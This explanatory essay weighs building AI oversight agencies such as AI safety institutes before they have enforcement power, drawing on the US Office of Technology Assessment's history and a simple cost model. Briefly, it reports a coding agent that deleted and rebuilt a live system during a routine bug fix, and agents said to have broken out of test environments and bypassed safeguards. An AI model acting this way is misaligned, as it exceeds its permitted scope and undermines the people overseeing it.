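# Should AI oversight agencies be built before there is anything to enforce?

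## What an oversight body without enforcement power does

Governments often create an organisation to study a new technology before they pass any law about it. Such an anticipatory body may brief legislators, test products or publish warnings, but it lacks enforcement power, which is the legal authority to order a company or person to act or to stop, and to punish refusal. The US Congress had such a body until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment, which covered all kinds of technology. Committees under the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, did comparable work from the 1970s on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Governments have been building such bodies for artificial intelligence since 2023, and whether they should depends largely on what a body can achieve without enforcement power.

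Most of the new bodies are called AI safety institutes. These are government organisations whose technical staff test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three belonged to the government, relied on technical experts, focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Testing was the core of their work, and it informed their research, their contributions to standards and their work with one another. An international network of such bodies had ten members by February 2026. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists them,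 including the United States, Japan and Kenya. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses the American institute. Most members cannot compel anyone. The EU's AI Office can, because it enforces the EU's AI Act, and it was the only body with regulatory powers in a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 its official NIST page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On that page, the agency still describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards.

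### Three meanings of "nothing to enforce"

People who say that an AI agency would have nothing to enforce may mean that no binding rules exist. Britain was in that position in late 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the country's AI security research but found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The first gap it listed was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. A tester who finds that a model gives useful help to an attacker has no breach to report, because nobody has defined how much help is too much.

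The phrase can also mean that rules exist but nobody has the power to act on a violation. According to the Centre for Future Generations, governments and AI companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. A company could publicly break that promise without penalty. A voluntary scheme can be weaker still if outsiders cannot read its terms, because they cannot tell whether a company has kept to them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the US government had finished its framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it.

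"Nothing to enforce" may also mean that nobody has demonstrated any harm. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Signals in the Noise*, which proposes an international system for detecting AI that operates outside human control. They drew on 14 expert interviews and acknowledged that they could not check their methods against real cases, because none had been confirmed by June 2026. They wanted the monitoring built anyway, because the traces it would rely on may become harder to observe as AI agents move from commercial cloud services to privately run machines. Their nearest example was a modest incident in December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

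By November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. It is now hard to claim that AI agents in general have caused no demonstrated harm, though there is still no demonstrated case of the catastrophes that most worry the institutes' founders.

Each meaning of "nothing to enforce" calls for a different remedy. A legislature can write missing rules and give an existing body the power to apply them. But if evidence of harm is missing, legislation cannot supply it, and someone has to watch the technology or wait. The argument for waiting because the dangers are speculative therefore has little bearing on a country like Britain, where Parliament already knows of incidents but has not passed a statute to address them.

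### From advice to the power to stop

Oversight powers form a rough scale, and what changes along it is the cost of ignoring the body that holds them.

Policymakers can ignore advice without penalty. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, wrote studies for congressional committees, whose members were free to disregard them. An oversight body that can also publish its findings reaches customers, journalists and rival firms, any of whom may act on a finding that the government has ignored. The American institute used this power in 2026 when it assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in evaluations that NIST lists on its public site. Its staff needed nobody's permission to test the models because both are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the numerical parameters that make them work.

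Pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, usually requires the developer's consent, and the testers see only what the developer agrees to show them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for such testing with the US government in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers can benefit too. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the US AI Safety Institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models, as NIST announced.

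Consent of this sort is not entirely free. Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' place in government had probably helped them negotiate access, because refusing a voluntary request may lead to a compulsory one. If they are right, companies agree to testing partly because they expect laws that would require it, and voluntary testing should weaken wherever companies stop expecting such laws. Consent can also fail for reasons outside the relationship between company and institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British institute had no legal means of objecting, and access resumed after 17 days.

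A body that controls money can go further and attach conditions to it, as the National Institutes of Health did when it made safety guidelines for recombinant DNA work a condition of its grants. The influence of such a condition depends on how much the recipient needs the money, so a firm that pays for its own research can decline it.

Stronger powers depend on law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has all of them, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how it uses them for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA can demand information from manufacturers, who have a duty to report, and it keeps a database of adverse events. Devices also need its marketing authorization, which more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices had received by early 2025. It can stop a product through a recall or by withdrawing the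 authorization.

Licensing and stopping are plainly enforcement. The authority to demand models, records or entry (access power) is a halfway case, because a company must hand over what the body asks for but can keep selling its product regardless of what the body finds. Many of the gaps listed by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concern access or enforcement powers. It found no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The British institute's authority over developers is limited to testing their models with their consent.

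Rost borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It requires information about what someone has done, a debate in which that person must justify it, and a judgment with consequences. The FDA meets all three conditions. An anticipatory body can supply information, and can sometimes embarrass a company into a debate by publishing it, but the consequences have to come from a legislator, a funder, a customer, a court or the developer's own management. The body's influence is hard to measure because it shows up in other people's decisions.

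### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic argument about timing comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time people can see the effects, the technology has spread, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

An anticipatory body tries to reduce ignorance about AI while change is still easy. The UK government came close to stating this aim in its November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which gave the institute the mission of preventing surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute's first task was to set up tests for powerful new models before they launched.

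Early knowledge addresses only half of the dilemma, because somebody must still be able to act on what the testers learn. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that a government might begin by gathering information and stay ready to switch quickly to active steering once the uncertainty had fallen. The institutes would make that switch possible without necessarily doing the steering themselves. The plan is sensible in principle, but it fails if the means of steering take longer to build than the technology takes to spread.

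Governments may have less time to respond to AI than to most technologies, which become entrenched over years as factories, suppliers and habits grow up around them. A developer can lose control of an open-weight model on the day of release, because nobody can recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that first sees a worrying cyber ability in a closed model on its release day might therefore have about half a year before anyone can download something similar. Testing the model before release adds a little time, but few legislatures pass a statute that quickly.

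Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. His book assumes that forecasts will be wrong, so it recommends favoring decisions that can be reversed and keeping technologies open to correction. By that reasoning, an institute's predictions may be the least valuable thing about it. Its trained staff, working tests and regular contact with developers would still be useful to a government even if all the forecasts were wrong.

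### Outcomes and their signs

Oversight bodies without enforcement power have had several outcomes, and the same body can have more than one over time.

An oversight body without enforcement power is meant to produce useful knowledge, and the best evidence that it has is that somebody changed a decision because of a finding. Output alone is weaker evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, which is a real achievement for such a young body. The evidence would be stronger with a record of which flaws the developers then fixed, and stronger still if the developers' own staff would have missed those flaws.

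Capture occurs when a public body steadily shifts from serving the public interest to serving the interests of those it watches. The institutes are exposed to it because they need the companies' goodwill to do their work, and Araujo and colleagues reported concern that a close, productive relationship with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. One sign of capture is that the body withholds or softens a finding because a developer would dislike it. But some findings are withheld for good reason, such as a method for making a model assist with a weapon. Judging whether withholding a finding indicates capture depends on who asked for it and whether officials with no stake in the company saw the full result.

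A finding may also disappear because the government wants it to. The administration in office can change a body's purpose, which is called redirection, without any company being involved. The American institute showed possible signs of redirection in 2026. In June its ability to share its evaluations with the public came into question, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), described a recent request that the institute's officials report informally to a White House office.

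Stalling is less visible, and happens when a body exists on paper but produces little that anyone uses, or closes before it is needed. Senior posts that stay empty are an early sign, and a long run of reports that nobody cites is a later one. New organisations deserve some patience, though. Araujo and colleagues found no public updates from Canada's institute in 2024, but the government had announced its funding only that spring. Legal powers don't guarantee a quick start either. The Centre for Future Generations noted that the EU's AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. The British team, by contrast, had published a progress report and hired research leads within 81 days.

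Conversion happens when a voluntary or advisory body gains enforcement power, or when a regulator that inherits its staff and methods replaces it. The sign of conversion is a statute that lets the staff demand what they used to request, so a bill that only makes the body permanent does not qualify. In June 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a measure to put the American institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The institute's responsibilities had no basis in statute at the time, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted as a weakness. A legal basis would make the institute harder to abolish, but developers could still turn its testers away unless Congress also gave it the authority to require access.

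## Arguments for building the body early and for waiting

A body built early costs money from its first day, but much of its benefit may come only when a legislature passes a law that needs skilled people to apply it. Supporters of building early expect that assembling those skills will take years and that the law will come suddenly. Supporters of waiting doubt that a government can choose the right task for the body so soon, and some fear that its existence would make a law less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave the public exposed to serious harm.

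### The case for building early

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid restrictive AI rules for now but spend heavily on the staff, information and flexible legal authority they would need to make rules later. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Although nobody knows what such systems could do, Winter and Bullock think a technology of that military importance would need some government oversight. They argue that because the institutions take years to build, a government that starts once the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a similar warning about safeguards against the misuse of extremely advanced AI.

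Britain's departure from the European Union offers some evidence on how long a regulator takes to build expertise. When the transition period ended in December 2020, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over chemicals work that EU institutions had done. The National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) found that HSE's chemicals division had expanded its staff by 46% in 18 months but had trouble recruiting experienced toxicologists. The division reported spending a quarter of staff time on training in 2021-22, and HSE expected to need another four years to reach full capacity. Meanwhile, HSE extended approvals for some biocides that were due to expire, because it was still building its programme for assessing them.

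The public can suffer badly when a regulator learns on the job. The British government set up the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, and some projects need its approval before construction can start. Approvals meant to take eight weeks could take up to a year, according to Building's *Evidence being heard by a House of Lords inquiry exposes fundamental flaws*. The House of Lords committee found that residents were waiting longer for dangerous cladding to be removed while leaseholders' costs rose, according to FIA's *Building Safety Regulator Delays "unacceptable" Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025). The government responded in part by adding 100 technical staff, so it evidently thought a lack of expertise was part of the problem. People in the industry told Building that the reforms did little to address the problem.

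The best reply is that expertise takes time to build, but an agency may be able to acquire only some of it in advance. The chemicals regulator had extra money before the transition ended, but it could not tell how much work companies would bring until the work began to arrive. The Food Standards Agency, in a similar position, expected 150 applications to authorise products and had 428 in progress at the end of 2021. AI expertise may also become outdated quickly, because a test that is hard for one generation of models can be easy for the next. The British AI team's quick start suggests that a government in a hurry can recruit AI testers faster than toxicologists.

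Britain's Digital Markets Unit is a closer test. This team within the Competition and Markets Authority began work in April 2021 to prepare for a law on the largest technology companies. It had about 70 staff by May 2022, according to the authority's *Digital markets and the new pro competition regime* (2022). The law's digital markets provisions took effect on 1 January 2025. Six days later, the authority's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the final guidance had already been published and that two investigations would open that month. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) also records her plan to consult on possible requirements for a company while still investigating whether the regime should cover it.

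Nearly four years of preparation probably had a lot to do with that fast start. However, Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers*, reported in March that the unit's staff had fallen by 16% since the start of 2025, while critics were calling the authority's enforcement under-powered.

Nobody could have known in 2021 when the digital markets law would take effect, and unpredictable timing is an argument for preparing. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run separately: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists work out, and the politics of the day. A new law becomes much more likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Attention to a problem can shift suddenly, but Cairney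 and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple streams analysis* (2013) that policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are also willing and able to solve the problem.

These windows are short. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* explains that people who cannot use one must wait for the next. Policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a feasible solution, so successful advocates develop theirs in advance. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as writing that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to AI and warned that the opportunity to establish effective governance may not remain open indefinitely.

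Kingdon's account is easier to apply to past laws than to future ones. Cairney has since argued that the flexibility of its metaphor is a weakness, because most scholars who use it describe it superficially. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, argues that policy windows differ in size and may be harder to exploit than success stories suggest. A shock may not open a window. Britain already had its institute when Parliament learned of the incidents with AI agents, but no statute had followed by November 2026.

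An existing body can still influence what governments, including foreign ones, do when they act. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that were somewhat similar to the British institute's approach. The institute was also the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, attributes that access to the institute's early founding. Milton runs an AI verification company and wants the government to invest in that field next, so he has a stake in that conclusion.

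Libertarians have a different worry about a body that stands ready to shape the law. Bullock (2026) describes their concern that agencies with the capacity to regulate might see problems that don't exist. He concedes that he cannot rule out abuse, but he argues that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, and that companies might then prefer a government that knows how to regulate in a targeted way. This should persuade people who expect regulation, but it gives those who think regulation can be avoided little reason to support building the body early.

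### The case for waiting

Some writers want governments to rely on existing laws. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, who argues for "permissionless innovation", in which the state enforces existing law and helps industry write voluntary standards. A technology still gets some oversight under this approach, because courts apply criminal, contract and tort law where formal governance is missing. The California report illustrates this with the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a worm on the early internet in 1988.

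The most common argument for waiting is that early mandates address the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock give two good examples, although they favour building early. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer almost immediately made it mostly obsolete. A Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Regulatory regimes are also hard to change once a government has committed to them.

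These are examples of bad rules, and an anticipatory body makes no rules. If it studies the wrong danger, its managers can often change the research programme without a new statute. But the choice of what to study still matters, because a government that hires specialists in one kind of harm will hear more about that harm than about others. The British institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argued that testing frontier models would do nothing for real safety, and pointed instead to copyright disputes, the treatment of workers who label data, and the energy that server farms use.

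A body can also acquire a stake in the law it is preparing for. In July 2022 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, asked the British government to re-examine the evidence for the digital markets regime before legislating. The Digital Markets Unit was by then more than a year old. The IEA's *Powering up* (2022) lists the unit's official tasks, which included preparing for the regime and advising the government on establishing it. Staff with those tasks are badly placed to conclude that the regime is unnecessary. A body asked to find out whether rules are needed would have less of this problem.

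Even if a body studies the right danger, it may do harm by making people feel protected. As early as 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president that a federal commission could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for AI institutes, which want every leading developer to volunteer for testing. Egorov and Harstad (2017) reached a compatible result in a formal model, where the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

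Other research is less discouraging. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announcements of changed corporate practices could raise public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. Raimi (2022) notes that mild climate measures do not inevitably displace strong ones, and that such effects are often small. None of these experiments involved a government body that tests products, so they are indirect evidence for either side.

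British polls are more direct evidence, and they do not suggest that the AI Security Institute has made the public complacent. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie cites a December 2025 poll in which 89% of people wanted a new independent AI regulator, and a 2026 poll in which 85% wanted stronger laws. The institute had been running for about two years by the time of the first poll. It has also acknowledged that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

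Legislators may be reassured more easily than voters, or more willingly, because an existing body gives them a reason to postpone a difficult law. Ritchie reports an argument that Britain does not need a regulator for AI models because the institute already provides the protection. He answers that the institute can only warn, and compares it to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. A representative of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, takes a similar view in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, calling evaluations worth investing in but wanting legislation and robust enforcement to support them.

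Voluntary testing creates another reason for delay. Companies may tell the institute less if they fear that a regulator will use the information, so protecting the institute's good relations with developers becomes an argument against legislating. Ritchie takes this argument more seriously and would separate the institute from the regulator and strictly limit what they share. He is just as worried that voluntary testing will fail when it is most needed. As models become more dangerous, companies may have less reason to submit them, partly because a company that has received a warning could be sued for negligence.

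ITPro's *Why the UK is dragging its feet on regulating big tech* complained that the Digital Markets Unit still lacked its powers nearly two years after the government proposed it, and that the government had left the necessary legislation out of its 2022 programme. But this does not show that the unit caused the delay. Parliament might have taken just as long without it, and the authority would then not have begun recruiting until 2025.

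### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a mandate, meaning a law that gives a regulator enforcement power over the technology, arrives at a yearly rate *p*, and the government closes the anticipatory body at a yearly rate *q*. The body costs *c* a year. While it lasts, it produces interim knowledge worth *k* a year and does harm worth *h* a year through false reassurance or delay. If no such body exists when the mandate arrives, enforcement is unskilled for the first *L* years, and each of those years does society harm worth *D*.

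Each year that the body exists therefore brings a chance *p* of saving *LD*, plus a running balance of *k* − *h* − *c*. The body lasts 1/(*p* + *q*) years on average before either a mandate or a closure ends the comparison. Multiplying the yearly value by the average number of years gives the net value of building now instead of waiting:

**(*pLD* + *k* − *h* − *c*) / (*p* + *q*)**

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that a pound in ten years counts as much as a pound today. It also assumes that closing the body puts the government back where it would have been if it had waited, with no lasting benefit from the work already done.

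Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, so that a mandate takes five years to arrive on average, and that *q* is 0.05. Let *L* be 3 years, *D* £100 million and *c* £66 million. The body then has an 80% chance of surviving until the mandate, so its expected saving is £240 million. It lasts four years and costs £264 million on average. If *k* and *h* are both zero, building early loses £24 million. If the interim knowledge is worth £30 million a year, it adds £120 million over the four years, and building early gains £96 million.

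So the dispute depends on *k* and *h*. With these numbers, building early is worthwhile once the yearly value of the knowledge exceeds the yearly harm by £6 million, which is less than a tenth of the running cost. Winter and Bullock in effect set *h* at zero, because the only substantial costs they consider are costs to innovation. This lets them argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure even if the money were otherwise wasted. If, as a critic might think, the body does £30 million of harm a year by delaying a law, that harm would cancel the whole value of the knowledge and return the result to minus £24 million.

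The evidence that *k* is above zero is fairly good. The British institute's testers told The New York Times that they pass the flaws they find to developers, who try to fix them and report back. The monetary value of those repairs is much harder to estimate. The evidence on *h* comes mostly from experiments about other industries. The expected date of the law also matters, but building early can pay off even if the law is years away. If *k* is £30 million and *h* is zero, it pays off as long as the average wait for a mandate is less than about eight years.

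The risk of closure affects the result differently, as the table shows for three closure rates with *h* at zero.

| Yearly closure rate *q* | Net value if *k* = 0 | Net value if *k* = £30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£30 million | +£120 million |
| 0.05 | −£24 million | +£96 million |
| 0.2 | −£15 million | +£60 million |

Closing the body would end both its spending and its benefits. A higher risk of closure therefore reduces the number of years the body can be expected to run, which makes the total gain or loss smaller, but it doesn't change whether the benefits of an average year exceed the spending. On these assumptions, the fear that a later government will abolish the body is a weak reason not to found it.

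The formula treats the staff as fully skilled from the first day, which the chemicals regulator's experience makes doubtful. If each year of the body's life instead saves one unskilled year of enforcement, up to three, the gain falls from £96 million to about £25 million with *k* at £30 million and *q* at 0.05. Raising *q* to 0.2 turns that gain into a loss of about £3 million, because the government too often closes the body before its staff have learned enough to be useful.

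## Advising legislators: the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when many members felt that they relied too heavily on the president's departments for technical facts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes the Republican congressman Charles Mosher, who complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". OTA's job under the law was to provide early indications of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. It could not test anything itself, because the law barred it from operating laboratories.

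OTA's governing board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but apparently never did. Peter Blair, who ran OTA's energy programme, explained in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that government departments were sometimes reluctant to share data about their research, but usually gave way because the board's members included committee chairs who could issue subpoenas of their own.

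### How OTA produced a study

Most OTA studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history by Adam Keiper, explains that OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority-party member, to keep requests from becoming too partisan. Staff usually consulted other committees with a claim on the subject so that no powerful chair would be taken by surprise.

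The request then went to the Technology Assessment Board, which had to approve it before work could start. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board could also request studies itself, and OTA's director could start one after consulting the board.

Once the board had agreed, a small staff team recruited an advisory panel of people who were likely to disagree. For a 1993 study of the costs and profits of drug research, the panel included drug company officials, activists and economists. The panel advised, but the staff did most of the writing, held workshops, visited sites and asked outside reviewers to criticise their work. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. In its early years it had paid contractors to write many of the reports, but Blair recalled that congressional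 staff found these too abstract to use.

The finished report described several policies Congress might adopt and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. Blair said that OTA made recommendations in its first assessment and later decided this was probably a mistake. One leading congressman complained that members needed clear strategic advice instead of a list of options. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, criticized OTA's work for looking more objective than it could be. Somebody has to decide which effects of a technology matter enough to study, and that decision involves values even if the report recommends nothing.

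A full assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. Blair thought members read the reports less often than their staff did, so OTA also wrote one-page summaries.

Congress gave OTA $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, its last full year, nearly a fourfold increase after inflation. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143 employees, and contractors brought the workforce to about 200 in the early 1990s. Before it closed, OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

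### What Congress did with the findings

OTA's influence is easiest to trace in its work on the polygraph, or lie detector. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA how well the tests worked. OTA's staff reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees for security purposes. In criminal investigations the tests detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the tests. According to The New Atlantis, OTA's findings were a large part of the reason.

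A less famous study probably saved enough money to cover OTA's budget for many years. In 1994 the Social Security Administration, which pays Americans' state pensions, planned to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. OTA judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its service. Congress used options from the report to save several hundred million dollars, when OTA cost about $21 million a year.

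OTA's influence on electric power policy is harder to judge. In the 1980s it studied whether the industry could withstand more competition, when nuclear plants were running over budget and the country had too few transmission lines. Many utilities warned that competition would cause the system to collapse. OTA found that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Congress moved in that direction with the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which let the federal energy regulator order utilities to carry power sold by other companies. Blair told Statecraft that the study had helped Congress enormously and had led to further work on the electromagnetic fields around new power lines. He is well informed, but he was describing his own programme decades later, and Congress might have passed the same law without the study.

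He also described help that leaves little trace in the text of laws. While Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, OTA's staff modelled how particular provisions would affect particular states. Committee members from both parties used their work, and one senator called them "shared staff". They could answer questions quickly because they had already finished a long assessment of the subject.

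OTA's work on missile defence had the most serious political consequences. In April 1984, about a year after President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, OTA published a background paper by the physicist Ash Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter concluded that the chance of a working shield was too small to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). OTA's next report, in 1985, was more thorough and less certain, but still offered the shield's supporters little hope. In a third report, in 1988, OTA concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming missiles, and Democrats in Congress used this report to argue for scaling the programme back.

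The refusal to withdraw the paper is good evidence of independence. But the first paper was produced without the advisory panel and the consultation with opposing interests that OTA normally relied on, which left it open to attack. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the missile programme, although it judged OTA's usual quality controls as careful as those of similar agencies. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

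These cases are a small part of OTA's output and come mostly from people who admired it. The New Atlantis lists only a few other reports that correspond directly to laws, on subjects such as trucking and preventive healthcare. Some reports led Congress to drop a bill, which is harder to detect, and others were forgettable. The political scientist Bruce Bimber concluded that OTA seldom swung votes and mostly helped committees frame issues in obscure fields. Even so, the polygraph and Social Security reports pass a demanding test of usefulness, since Congress appears to have decided differently because of them.

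### How OTA became neutral

OTA did not start out with a reputation for neutrality. Its first director, Emilio Daddario, had proposed the office when he was a congressman, and some board members placed their own aides on his staff. Daddario resigned abruptly in May 1977. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that its chairman, the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy, had turned OTA into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take control, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out, but the episode confirmed many conservatives' suspicion that OTA was not neutral.

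Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took over and ended the board members' influence on hiring. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. Under Daddario, OTA had mostly answered short-term requests from Congress. Peterson wanted it to look further ahead, so he asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up a list of long-range topics, including water, food and population growth.

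There are two explanations for why the list failed. The New Atlantis emphasises the Republican senator Orrin Hatch, a board member who was upset that the list covered population growth and discussed contraception. Blair emphasises that several committee chairs sat on the board, and every study OTA chose for itself would use staff and funds they wanted for their own requests. Blair's explanation seems more important, because that conflict would have arisen whatever the topics were. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half in the job.

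His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, stayed until 1993. He kept the independent staff but let the committees set most of the agenda. OTA surveyed them regularly to anticipate what they would want. Some studies, including the one on electric power, were still forward-looking. OTA's credibility rose under this arrangement, but it did less of the long-range work that Peterson had wanted.

Bimber used this history to argue in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that neutrality was OTA's strategy for survival. An adviser with one powerful client can do well by supporting whatever that client wants. But OTA had clients from both parties and both chambers, and any of them could attack its budget, so taking sides was dangerous. The drawback was that OTA never gave either side a decisive advantage, so neither had a strong reason to fight for it.

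### The closure in 1995

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The next year's budget bill for the legislative branch contained no money for OTA when it reached the House floor.

OTA's supporters nearly saved it. The Republican Amo Houghton proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from all members. According to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the House accepted Houghton's version but then rejected the amendment as a whole by one vote. Democrats said that the Republican leadership had ignored two of their members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to a second vote, and the plan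 passed. A month later, the Senate rejected a similar plan, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reported.

| Date in 1995 | Question | Votes for saving OTA's functions | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House: adopt Houghton's cheaper plan | 228 | 201 |
| 21 June | House: add the plan to the budget bill | 213 | 214 |
| 22 June | House: the same question, repeated | 220 | 204 |
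| 20 July | Senate: keep OTA's functions for $15 million | 45 | 54 |

Members of both chambers then met to settle the differences between their bills. AIP expected all but one of the group's Republicans to oppose keeping OTA. On 27 July the group decided to close it, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, and it shut on 29 September.

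Closing OTA saved little. It cost about 1% of the legislative branch's budget, and both rescue plans would already have cut its spending by about a third. The final bill also set aside $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The same bill cut the House's own spending by $57.2 million and its committee staff by a third.

Bimber's theory fits this record only in part. OTA had many supporters, some of them Republicans, and a majority of the House voted to save it. Hatch, who had clashed with Peterson in the 1970s, co-sponsored the effort to save it in the Senate. He is unlikely to have done so if he still thought OTA served the Democrats, so neutrality had probably won it some support. But few members would fight hard for it. AIP thought it unlikely that either chamber would reject the whole bill over OTA, or that President Clinton would veto it.

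The Congressional Research Service was also neutral, and it survived. But it served every member, whereas OTA worked mainly for committee chairs. According to Blair, about a third of the membership had changed in the new Congress, and the newcomers neither knew nor cared what OTA was. OTA's weak support may therefore have had more to do with whom it served than with its refusal to take sides. If so, a similar body that answered questions from ordinary members might win more support while staying neutral.

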